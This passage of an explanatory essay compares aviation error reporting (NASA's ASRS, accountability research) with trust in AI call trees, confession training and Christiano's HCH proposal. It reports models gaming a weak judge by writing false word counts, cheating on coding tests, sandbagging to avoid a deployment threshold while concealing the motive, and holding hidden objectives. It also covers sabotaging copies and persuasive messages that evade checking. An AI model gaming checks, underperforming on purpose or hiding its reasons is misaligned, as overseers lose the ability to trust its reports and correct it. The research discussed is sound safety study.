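Later work suggests that prompts can sometimes override training that rewards any answer over none, although Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that they can't. The effect depends so much on phrasing that such prompts are a fragile safeguard. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers gave Gemma 3 27B instructions whose wording had worked for GPT-4o, but it hardly ever declined to answer until the required confidence reached 80 per cent. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined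 more than 80 per cent of questions when the required confidence was 100 per cent.

A model told to answer only when it is 75 per cent sure might decline more often because it has become more hesitant about everything, not because it is following the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) proposes checking this by separately asking the model how likely its answer is to be right.

Training with the penalty had a much larger effect than stating it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models to maximise a score that fell with each wrong answer. On hard mathematics problems, increasing the penalty from zero to ten points cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent. But the model also declined 34 per cent of the problems, so its share of correct answers fell from about 89 to 63 per cent. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 points taught the model to decline everything.

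These models became more careful even though they had nothing at stake when they answered. The penalty applied only during training, where it shaped their weights. This is the best reason to think that a call tree can have the caution people hope a personal stake would provide, without having such a stake. (Whether the simulated humans in HCH would have self-interest is a separate dispute.) But the models' caution was largely fixed by the end of training. One model was trained to adjust to whatever penalty its prompt stated, and it responded in the right direction but only weakly.

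In a call tree, "I don't know" can be useful because the parent can ask again or send the question elsewhere. Repeating the question when a trained model declined to answer raised its accuracy on the logic puzzles from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent. This only helps with errors that the model suspects. Even the co-pilot in Paris, who was about to take off in the aircraft himself, accepted the wrong figure of 243 tonnes twice.

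## Confidential error reports: what accountability does for a crew

The Air France crew who took off from Paris using speeds for the wrong weight had to explain themselves to investigators. Most crews who make a mistake never face an inquiry, because the aircraft lands safely and nobody outside the cockpit finds out. Other crews can learn from such a mistake only if those who made it report it, and they have good reason not to if they might be punished.

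For 50 years the United States has dealt with this problem by letting people report their mistakes in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system removes only some of the accountability a pilot normally faces, which helps show what accountability does for a crew.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

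The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their certificates, so pilots would be reporting their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The FAA soon decided that the programme would work much better if the reports went to NASA, which has no such powers. NASA began receiving them in April 1976. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let its analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

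### From a report to a repainted taxiway

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) lists 11,992 reports received in June 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 5,792 of them, flight attendants 2,022, and general aviation pilots, who include private flyers, 1,896. Air traffic controllers, dispatchers and mechanics together sent about 1,060, and NASA groups the remaining 1,218 as "Military/Other".

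Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA eventually destroys the original report, after which only the reporter can prove who wrote it.

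If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, but has no authority to order a correction. In 2023, after one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X on a stretch of pavement so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway in bad weather. Another alert concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop, so a pilot and a controller could each follow their chart correctly and expect the aircraft to turn different ways.

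Some reports have contributed to wider changes. NASA credits the system with considerable input into the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. It also says that the change of title from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring" originated with the system.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Most reports now go to the reporter's employer, an airline, before they reach NASA. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimated that the agency would receive 126,000 aviation reports a year, including 107,100 that airlines would forward from their own reporting schemes.

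### What the protection covers

Reporters get two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA will not ask NASA for a report or use one to punish anybody, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller who saw an aircraft in the wrong place. It can then investigate and find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

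- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the reporter's proof of filing. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

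A pilot therefore gains nothing by reporting a deliberate violation, but one who reports an accidental violation may avoid the penalty. The finding of a violation can still stand, and it could rule out a second waiver within five years. The FAA has given up punishment only where it was least likely to prevent a repetition, since the threat of a penalty does little to prevent mistakes people don't know they are making.

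### Good for finding hazards, bad for counting them

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not check whether reports are true. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, fewer than 20 per cent of reports enter the database that researchers can search. People also choose what to report, and the waiver gives them an extra reason to report a violation that the FAA may already know about. The encyclopaedia article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions that people have often wrongly treated the reports as a statistically valid sample.

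The system received about 8,800 reports a month in 2023 and nearly 12,000 in June 2026. This is not evidence that flying has become more dangerous, because airlines may be forwarding more reports. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The system's value is easier to show for individual hazards, because one report of a discrepancy between two charts is enough to make somebody compare them.

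A known hazard can go unfixed. In a report that NASA published in August 2026, a controller described a jet and a light aircraft on a collision course near Teterboro Airport, outside New York. The controller was "absolutely begging" for somebody to review the approach and wrote that colleagues had complained about it for years. If that is right, the people who used the approach had long known about the problem, but nobody with the power to fix it had done so.

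### When having to explain yourself helps

Accountability can serve three functions for a crew: motivating care beforehand, helping people find the causes of a mistake afterwards, and ensuring that someone acts on the lesson. The American system divides these functions among several organizations. The FAA can still penalize deliberate violations, NASA looks for causes without keeping names, and airports, airlines and regulators have to act on what NASA finds.

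Psychologists have tested the first job experimentally. In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that expecting to justify a judgement improves it only under special conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and the reasoning behind the judgement, not just the outcome. Under these conditions people tend to look for flaws in their own reasoning before somebody else can.

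People who have to justify their views tend to move towards their audience's opinion if they know it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people read the evidence in a murder case. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first. Telling people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict removed this bias, but telling them afterwards did not.

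Judging people by results can also backfire. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people who expected to be judged on how they made their decision put less money into a failing product than people who expected to be judged on how it turned out. Extra effort doesn't help someone who lacks the necessary knowledge, and Lerner and Tetlock found that it can make people give more weight to irrelevant details.

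These studies mostly used short laboratory tasks with little at stake, so they are only a rough guide to behavior in a cockpit. But they suggest why accountability to a captain differs from accountability to a neutral reviewer. A first officer who hesitates to challenge a captain already knows the captain's opinion. NASA's analysts want an accurate account and have no stake in the answer, but they ask after the event, when people are inclined to defend themselves. Lifting the penalty removes one reason for people to be defensive.

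In the August 2026 issue, a private pilot reported straying half a mile into controlled airspace around Monterey, California, for about a minute. The pilot blamed their own loss of awareness, their decision to fly under the restricted area instead of over it, and repeated radio calls that nobody answered. They suggested putting a radio relay on a ridge south of Carmel. The FAA would need only the aircraft's position to penalise the pilot, but knowing about the dead spot in radio coverage is more useful to everyone else who flies there.

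### What is left of the three jobs for a stateless call

A call cannot fear an inquiry. A designer can add "you will have to justify this answer" to its input, but that is only more text, and Belotti and colleagues found that a promise of payment made almost no difference to models' scores. Training has more effect. A judge that scores a model's answers during training is somewhat like an audience, and some of the same problems arise. OpenAI has found that models can become overly agreeable when training rewards users' preferences too strongly, much as people shift towards the views of an audience when they know what those views are. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are therefore a sensible checklist for designing a judge, although their evidence is about people.

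Finding the cause of an error should be easier with calls than with pilots. A pilot's memory of an incident fades and shifts, whereas a log can keep every word that a call received and produced. The designer can also question a call after it finishes. A language model's internal state depends on its weights and its input text, so feeding the saved text to the same model very nearly recreates the state in which the call finished. This requires a complete record. In the recursive design of Yang and colleagues, a child call's working disappears from the tree when the call returns its answer, so the designer would need to store a copy elsewhere.

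The lesson is harder to pass on, because a model call doesn't retain a correction as a novice in a navigation team would. But once somebody retrains the model or changes its instructions, the change applies to every later call, whereas NASA's newsletter helps only the pilots who read it. Retraining can also alter behaviour that was fine before, so a correction needs testing.

A court can hold the people who run the system liable for a wrong answer, even though it can't punish the model call that produced it. Liability gives these operators a reason to test the system and keep good logs, but it may also give them a reason to keep quiet about faults. If an operator fixes a fault without telling others, other operators remain as uninformed as TWA's pilots were in 1974.

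### Training a model to report on itself

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a way to get reports from the model itself. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

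During training, a separate judge scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a programming test and admits it keeps the reward from cheating and earns more for the admission. This is more generous than the FAA's waiver, which excludes deliberate violations. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) compares the arrangement to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep the proceeds.

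Honesty can be the better strategy even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a false claim of good behaviour would get past the judge half the time. Honesty is still better if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, and it usually should, because checking one fault that somebody has pointed out is easier than searching a whole answer for faults. The case for honesty is weaker when the fault is subtle. If the judge would miss a hidden fault 99 times in 100 and would understand an honest explanation of it only 95 times in 100, keeping quiet works slightly more often.

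OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put the required number after a sentence whether or not the count was right. In one letter it wrote "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words. The judge got worse at spotting failures in the main answers as training went on, but the confessions it scored improved until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

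On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. OpenAI defines this as a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. The model would therefore have concealed or missed about 9 per cent of its violations if half the answers broke an instruction, and 44 per cent if only a tenth did.

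OpenAI found that almost all the missed cases came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. That is more reassuring about deception than about reliability. The co-pilot in Paris could not have reported the weight error before take-off, because he believed that the aircraft weighed 243 tonnes.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say that it was unsure. More thorough reporting would produce the same improvement as more honest reporting, so the comparison doesn't establish which one the training taught.

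In one test, however, Barak and colleagues told the model that scoring above 50 per cent would stop its developers from deploying it, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay under the limit, so a designer would not have learned why the answers were wrong. The researchers also found that a program monitoring for bad behaviour often did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, although some of the tests suited confessions poorly. A confession follows a fixed form, so it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

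Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit simple factual mistakes and then questioned them about hidden objectives. The trained models scored 0.98 on a detection scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objectives and false alarms, while the untrained ones lied and scored 0. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer, so this training cannot change how the model does its ordinary work.

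Models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B with 40 questions about each of four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. It falsely confessed 7 or 8 of the 40 times for each trait, while two Qwen models did so at most once. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted fault gave a specific and sinister-sounding confession. Among the models with an implanted fault, confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question.

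A designer should therefore treat a confession as NASA treats a pilot's report, as a reason to investigate. An admission that a sentence has the wrong number of words is easy to check against the log, but a claim to have followed every instruction is about as hard to check as the answer itself.

### Taking an answer on trust

Suppose a call tree works on the novice's harbour problem, tells the captain to turn round 26 miles from harbour, and reports no faults. Philosophers of testimony, who study how we learn from what others tell us, disagree about what would give the captain good reason to believe it.

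In separate 2005 papers, Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defended the assurance view, which holds that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this is itself a reason to believe them. Moran contrasts telling with a photograph, which is evidence whatever anyone meant by it. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. If a quartermaster tells the captain "26 miles" and is wrong, he has let the captain down, and the captain can hold him accountable for it.

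Reliabilists judge a belief by how often the process that produced it gets things right. Alvin Goldman developed this approach for beliefs in general, and Sanford Goldberg extended it to testimony by counting what goes on in the speaker's mind as part of the process. On this view, the captain should believe the quartermaster if the quartermaster, the chart and the captain's judgement of whom to trust together produce true beliefs reliably enough.

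Jennifer Lackey objects to the assurance view with the case of an eavesdropper. Someone who overhears the quartermaster has received no assurance and has no right to complain if the figure is wrong, yet seems to have as good a reason as the captain to believe it. The Paris co-pilot also poses a problem for the view, because he would presumably have vouched sincerely for the wrong figure of 243 tonnes. A defender can reply that an assurance counts only if the speaker is trustworthy, but then the reason to believe the speaker seems to come mostly from their reliability.

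Reliabilists also have a problem, because any answer can be counted as the product of many different processes. A tree might get 99 per cent of arithmetic puzzles right but only 70 per cent of problems about planning a voyage, and fewer still when the ship's speed changes on the way. The captain's confidence should depend on which of these records applies, but reliabilism doesn't determine which one does. For a new kind of question, there may be no record at all.

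If no component takes responsibility for an answer, a reliabilist can still judge it by the tree's error rate on similar problems, just as navigators rely on a gyrocompass. On the assurance view, the calls have not told the captain anything. Their answer may still be good evidence, as a photograph can be, but if the captain wants someone to vouch for it, a person or company outside the tree has to do so.

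An operator could do that, but would need the track record to do it responsibly, and a record supports only a general promise. The operator can say that 99 answers in 100 are right without having looked at this one, whereas the quartermaster can check the 26 miles on the chart again and then stand behind that figure. A reliabilist would reply that the quartermaster's assurance, too, is only as reliable as his record.

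## Humans consulting copies of themselves: the HCH proposal

HCH is based on the hope that a captain who knows nothing about a call tree's record could still trust its answer if every step in the tree is one a sensible person would have taken. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed HCH in January 2016 as a precise way to define what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for.

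### A person who can consult himself

Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore put a subquestion to a copy of himself, who can put a smaller one to another copy, and so on. Written out, the definition is:

HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to question Q when he can put questions to HCH.

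HCH is defined in terms of itself, so the definition does not always determine a single answer. Suppose Hugh hears a yes-or-no question and repeats whatever the machine tells him. Both "yes" and "no" then fit the definition. A worse solution is a message so persuasive that anyone who reads it passes it on as their own answer. If every copy returns that message, every copy is doing what Hugh would do, so the message fits the definition too.

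Building the system from the bottom removes the ambiguity:

- HCH₀(Q) is Hugh's answer when he has no machine.
- HCH₁(Q) is Hugh's answer when he can consult HCH₀.
- HCHₙ(Q) is Hugh's answer when he can consult HCHₙ₋₁.

Each level depends only on the one below it, so the recursion has to stop. But if every Hugh passes the question down unchanged, the last one answers it alone and the rest only relay his answer. To get any benefit from the copies, Hugh must ask only questions simpler than the one he received, and answer directly once a question is simple enough. A Hugh trying to prove a theorem might ask for proofs of three smaller results that together imply it. A copy who receives one of these proves it, splits it again, or reports that he made no progress. Since the copies share no memory, they may prove the same small result thousands of times in different parts of the tree.

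Real programs need a firmer limit. Yang and colleagues treat the output of a recursive model as undefined if the top call never returns, and they give the model a fixed number of steps in their experiments. Ought, a research organisation that studied how far people can divide up their thinking, proposes a budget in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each caller gives part of its allowance of calls to each child, which returns whatever it doesn't use.

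Suppose, for example, that the top call has an allowance of 121 calls, and that each call uses one and divides the rest equally among three children. Each call at the next four levels would then receive 40, 13, four and one, respectively. The 81 calls at the bottom would have nothing left to delegate and would have to answer by themselves.

Designers of current systems have good reason to keep call trees shallow. By default, the top model in *Recursive Language Models* can call other models, but those models can't make further calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the work with two different models, reports that deeper recursion led them to make redundant calls, break the required output format and take far longer.

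### Teaching a model to replace the tree

Nobody can run HCH itself, which would need an unlimited supply of identical people, each frozen in mid-thought while the others worked. Iterated amplification is a way to approximate it by training. As *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* describes it, the cycle has three steps:

1. A person receives a question, puts a few subquestions to a model, and combines the replies into an answer.
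2. The model learns to produce that final answer directly, without help.
3. The person starts again with the improved model as helper.

At first the model answers at random and is no help, so it learns to answer only the questions the person can answer unaided. Once it can answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates the work of an exponentially large team, although nobody has to run more than one level of the tree at a time.

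In one of the paper's puzzles, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to find where an item will be after, say, 16 shuffles. The helper system asks the model where the item will be after eight shuffles, then asks where an item starting from that place will be after eight more. Once the model has learned to answer questions about eight shuffles, the helper system can use it to teach 16, and then 32.

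In the experiments, a short hand-written program, rather than a person, split up each question in this and four similar puzzles, and a second network learned to imitate the program. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 splitting decisions from the program for each puzzle, while the model trained on answers needed tens of millions of them. This shows that the training cycle can work when somebody already knows how to divide the problem. The paper says the experiments do not show whether people can divide up interesting real problems.

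Errors accumulated even in these puzzles. The trained model was always somewhat less accurate than the assisted system it imitated. The assisted system was slightly less accurate at each harder level because it needed several correct replies from the level below.

The designers gave the program some protection against bad replies. When the replies to its subquestions were inconsistent, it returned a question mark instead of an answer. In a puzzle about the shortest path through a network, it asked the model for the first stop on the route and then looked up whether that stop was next to the starting point. The lookup was always correct. Like the third bearing on a navy chart, it could reveal a bad reply without showing what the right one was.

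### Why each copy gets only a few minutes

These proposals limit thinking time partly because long examples are slow to collect. A model needs many examples to learn how a person answers questions, and one example of a person thinking for 1,000 days takes as long to collect as 144,000 examples of ten minutes each. Training a model on the short examples and then letting it think for longer isn't an adequate substitute, because people who have worked on a problem for years may think in ways that never occur in the first ten minutes.

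The other reason is that the work can be inspected. Ought's *Factored Cognition* is about whether workers who don't know the big picture can solve hard problems through small contributions, and it gives 15 minutes as an example of a short work period. A worker who starts from a written question and stops after 15 minutes can't spend weeks developing an understanding that nobody else can examine. Workers pass everything to each other in writing. Ought calls a system process-based if people supervise its reasoning steps, and outcome-based if they supervise only its final results.

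In iterated amplification, a reviewer can read how the person split a question and combined the replies. But the model learns only to reproduce the final answer, and it may do so by a quite different route. The reviewer has therefore approved the steps that produced the training examples, which may differ from those the model follows when somebody relies on it.

Short calls also lose whatever a worker understood but didn't write down. If a worker has to wait for a reply, Ought prefers to have someone else take over when it arrives. The new worker has the notes but none of the first one's half-formed ideas, like the imaginary pilot who takes a seat halfway through a descent. But that pilot could rely on speed cards and markers that airlines had refined over many years, while a worker in the tree depends on notes that a stranger wrote a few minutes earlier, about a problem that may never have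 come up before.

### When one error in 121 calls is enough

If each of the 121 calls in the tree described above has an independent 2 per cent chance of error, and any one error spoils the final answer, then the chance that the final answer is right is 0.98 to the power of 121, or about 9 per cent.

The assumption that any error ruins the result is pessimistic, since a parent may notice that a reply makes no sense. If parents caught and corrected nine errors in ten, the chance of a correct result would rise to 78 per cent. Error correction is also why the navy teams could tolerate so many mistakes.

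Larger trees require much lower error rates. When somebody asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each had a day to think and could ask ten questions, one participant hopefully guessed that they could start with no knowledge of calculus and discover general relativity. Another doubted it, because one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion calls, or three million years of work. For an even chance that none of the calls contains an error, the error rate per call would have to be below one in 1.6 billion.

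### Three copies in place of one

Christiano's answer to this problem is reliability amplification, which combines several copies into a group that fails less often than any one of them. He was mainly concerned with a copy that stops trying to help, but the method could also apply to one that makes arithmetic errors.

Three copies discuss the question, and each proposes an answer. Each then approves as many proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random from those with the most approvals. If each copy has an independent 2 per cent chance of going wrong, two or more will go wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time. Exactly one will go wrong in nearly 6 per cent of cases, and the result then depends on whether the two good copies can recognise the bad proposal.

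All of the group's improvement over a single copy comes from the copies' ability to judge answers. If they can't tell good answers from bad, a random choice among the three proposals would be bad 2 per cent of the time, the same rate as a single copy. If the good copies always recognise each other's answers, the failure rate falls to 0.12 per cent and about 87 per cent of the 121-call trees survive.

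Good copies can easily agree on a sum, because they will arrive at the same number, but agreement is harder when a question has many acceptable answers. Christiano describes a copy that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the good copies cannot agree on which answer to prefer, they may be unable to single out the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent.

Tasks with several stages are also harder to coordinate, because each copy may propose the first step of a different sound plan. Once the group takes one copy's first step, only that copy knows the rest of the plan, so the others can't take over if that copy fails. They need to agree on a shared plan and write it down, which takes up some of their few minutes. Christiano also assumes that the copies are about equally able, because a much cleverer bad copy could persuade the other two.

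The biggest assumption is that failures happen independently. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes rare random failures from failures caused by particular inputs. If a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies of him produces ten saboteurs. Suppose half of the 2 per cent error rate came from questions that mislead all three copies. Even if every other error were caught, only about 29 per cent of the trees would survive, instead of 87 per cent.

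### Hiding the bad argument from everyone

Christiano's remedy for misleading inputs, security amplification, is to break a question into pieces so small that no copy sees a whole dangerous argument. He hopes the simplest message that could corrupt Hugh is more complicated than the simplest pieces Hugh needs to handle. If so, a group of Hughs who see only simple pieces will be harder to corrupt than Hugh himself.

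Christiano gives rough numbers for how simple the pieces should be. He would feel fairly safe if the people in the tree faced questions from a set of about 100 million, because people could search that set for dangerous questions in advance. He would feel quite unsafe if the number were 10³⁰. He estimates that ten people, each trying one question every 30 seconds, would get through about two million in a working year. That is a fiftieth of the smaller set, and he expects testers to make up the difference by generating many candidates at once and concentrating on suspicious ones. These figures are guesses, and Christiano says that his formal definition of complexity can't be right.

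The tree would also lose abilities. Hugh may translate a French sentence well because he reads it as a whole and has a feel for the language that he can't put into words. If no copy is allowed to see the entire sentence, the translation gets worse. Christiano says that after enough rounds of this, the system may have no knowledge of French left and have to rely on advice such as consulting a dictionary.

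Seifert and Hutchins found that navy teams caught errors partly because the sailors could see and hear each other's work. Security amplification deliberately limits how much of each other's work the workers can see. Ought recognises that every worker may act sensibly on what they see while the whole computation goes wrong, and proposes a command that would let any worker request the record of the entire tree. But a large record is too long for one worker to read, so the workers would have to divide up the checking, and they could make the same kinds of mistakes there.

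### A hired worker, a table or a manual

Whether the tree deserves trust depends on who Hugh is assumed to be and how he prepared. William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes three ways to picture him.

| Picture | Who does the work | Why one might trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk worker | Bob, whom somebody hired from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs | He means well, reasons like a human and writes messages that others can read |
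| Lookup table | Nobody. A safety team led by Alice has written a response to each of 100 million possible questions | The team knows the subject and has tested the table |
| Overseer's manual | Bob, after studying a manual that Alice's team wrote | The team has experimented with people like Bob and monitors his work |

Saunders explains the similarity between the table and the manual by comparing them to two ways of translating every possible ten-word English sentence into German. A complete list of translations would be far too long to write, but a trained translator can produce any entry on demand. In the same way, once Bob has learned the manual, he can take the place of a table too long to write out.

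Saunders thinks Bob's good intentions are not enough. A well-meaning person with a few minutes and no preparation could hand part of the work to an unsafe process without realising it. The navy's novice also meant well, and reading a page on return voyages could have taught him to allow for the trip back.

A manual of this kind would supply much of what professional training gives a crew. Standard callouts let two pilots who have never met fly together. Similarly, the manual could tell each worker how to phrase a subquestion, when to pass on the original problem, which replies to check, and what a word such as "safe" means throughout the tree. Shared definitions would help with another worry about long chains of people, that each person understands a word slightly differently and the differences add up. Training the model on people using the manual teaches every copy at once.

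Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively about AI safety, replied that using the table and the manual loses part of the appeal of imitating humans, which was that ordinary human sense might cope with problems no researcher had foreseen. If Bob only carries out instructions, the researchers must again notice and solve every important problem in advance.

Saunders partly accepted this. He pointed out that Bob could still notice a typo in a question and answer it correctly, while a table would fail unless it included the misspelt version. He also conceded that Bob can notice fewer such things when he sees only small pieces.

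Evidence from cockpits supports Wei Dai's worry. Pilots have had thick manuals for decades, yet most of the catches that Berman and colleagues could trace came from extra checks pilots made on their own initiative. A designer would want Bob to learn the manual but keep the habit of looking beyond it, and dividing his questions into ever smaller pieces makes that harder.

### Would identical copies avoid office politics?

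Critics often compare HCH to an enormous bureaucracy, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* argues that copies should be easier to coordinate than a human team. The copies are all trained solely to solve the problem they receive, so nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". The collaboration also doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can learn from the improvement even if ten copies do only slightly better than one.

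Wei Dai makes a similar argument from economics. Theories of why firms and markets waste effort generally assume that the people in them want different things. For example, an employee exaggerates his contribution, or a seller hides what an item is worth to him. If everyone had the same values, most of the waste in these theories would disappear. Human organisations also have to economise on staff, while an HCH tree can add copies to check and coordinate the work.

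John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees. He calls his attack on HCH a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions. He says that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help. He has worked at start-ups of about 20 people who largely shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thinks the scarce resource is good ways to divide a problem into parts that people can work on separately and whose results still fit together.

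An engineer in the same debate described from experience how a team of ten designing a complicated device had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. Someone who knew only about the laser would never have found that solution. He thought that replacing the ten with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

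Wentworth also argues that shared goals don't solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which contributions made a result better or worse. In one shared house early in the Covid pandemic, for example, the housemates trusted each other to be honest but spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they estimated the risk of infection they had taken on and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Most of the negotiation stopped. Nobody had been cheating, but none of them had known how much an outing was worth to somebody else or how much it harmed the rest, and the price gave them that information.

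Wei Dai answers that laborious bookkeeping matters less to a tree with almost unlimited labour, whereas conflicting interests can stop people from making even an agreement that would benefit them all. Wentworth replies that some work can't be delegated, however much labour is available. A caller who can't tell a real expert from a convincing fake can't fix this by asking another copy to choose the expert, because he then has to judge whether that copy chose well. If the top question doesn't express what the asker wants, the copies further down have no way of knowing.

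Crews provide a partial test, since a pilot and co-pilot both want to land alive. The two pilots in Paris had no conflict over the aircraft's weight, and both entered 243 tonnes. The novice navigator had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Wentworth is clearly right that people with a common goal can make serious mistakes together. In several of the mistakes already described, somebody worked correctly on the wrong figure or question, which is the kind of mistake he has in mind.

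But the cockpit evidence also partly supports Wei Dai. If, in the accidents the NTSB studied, status and fear for their careers kept some first officers quiet about bad decisions, copies without careers would have less reason to stay quiet. Wentworth still expects some human reflexes to carry over into HCH, such as leaving out evidence against an answer one has already given.

He does accept one advantage of using a single model. A human organisation has to train each new member in its procedures, whereas a designer who has worked out a good procedure can give it to every copy for the same cost. He thinks that proposals should then put this at their centre and test it on people first. (He also points to Ought's disappointing trial of programmers solving puzzles in ten-minute relays.)

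A defender can reply that HCH needn't be efficient. The top copy could pass the original question, unaltered, to many groups that try different approaches and criticise each other, and could devote more than 99 per cent of the work to checking. If a careful Hugh still couldn't answer, he might at least say so. This makes the proposal more plausible, but it also means Hugh has to know how to organise a scientific community. Wentworth objects that if Hugh is expected to deal with each new difficulty, the proposal depends on a long list of skills that nobody has written down. Wentworth also suspects that most people believe an organisation made of copies of themselves would work unusually well, and that most of them are wrong.

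### Messages that rise because they persuade

Good intentions protect even less against a problem caused by the structure of the tree. Each parent receives several replies and decides which to use. If parents tend to choose the most convincing reply, the replies that reach the top will be those best at convincing people, and only some of them will be convincing because they are true.

Wentworth imagines a copy far down the tree that ignores its question, writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and gives a gripping argument. Each parent who finds the message important passes it up. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, and a larger tree gives such messages more chances to arise.

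An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. In the tree of 121 calls, a reply from the bottom must be accepted by four parents in turn to affect the final answer. Suppose each parent accepts an ordinary false reply 20 per cent of the time and an unusually persuasive one 90 per cent of the time. The ordinary reply then reaches the top about 0.16 per cent of the time, and the persuasive one about 66 per cent. Checking would therefore remove nearly all the ordinary false replies. But even if only one false reply in 100 were unusually persuasive to begin with, about four in five of the false replies that reached the top would be unusually persuasive.

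The example assumes that each parent judges a reply afresh by reading it, and that a reply that convinces one parent will also convince the next. It is reasonable to worry that the second assumption holds for copies of one person or model. A navigation team can catch errors more easily, because a wrong bearing usually produces a wide triangle on the chart, however confidently the bearing taker reported it.

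Christiano accepts that a group puts selection pressure on the ideas that spread through it, and that the results could be dangerous even if each member behaves well. He thinks reliability and security amplification could probably deal with this, since both can work on groups as well as individuals. But he calls it complicated and confusing, and says the tools to analyse it are missing. His methods should help, because they would make each copy harder to fool, but they would not stop copies with the same weaknesses from favouring the same misleading message.

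### Letting the tree run experiments

One suggestion in the debate was to put Hugh in a laboratory, so that the copies could test a good share of their subquestions by experiment. A false reply would then have to pass the test as well as convince the reader. In the invented example, suppose that tests at the bottom of the tree removed nine in ten false replies, whether or not they were persuasive. One-tenth as many would then reach the top. Four in five of those would still be persuasive, so the parents would judge no better, but they would have far fewer errors to judge.

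Wentworth says he would be much more optimistic about a tree with access to experiments. But he also expects people to avoid tests that would prove them wrong, without quite meaning to, and to blame a failed prediction on somebody else's subquestion. A designer could reduce this by having the program choose what to test. Someone also has to have a definite expectation before the result comes in, as the bearing takers showed when they missed bad readings while looking straight at the landmark.

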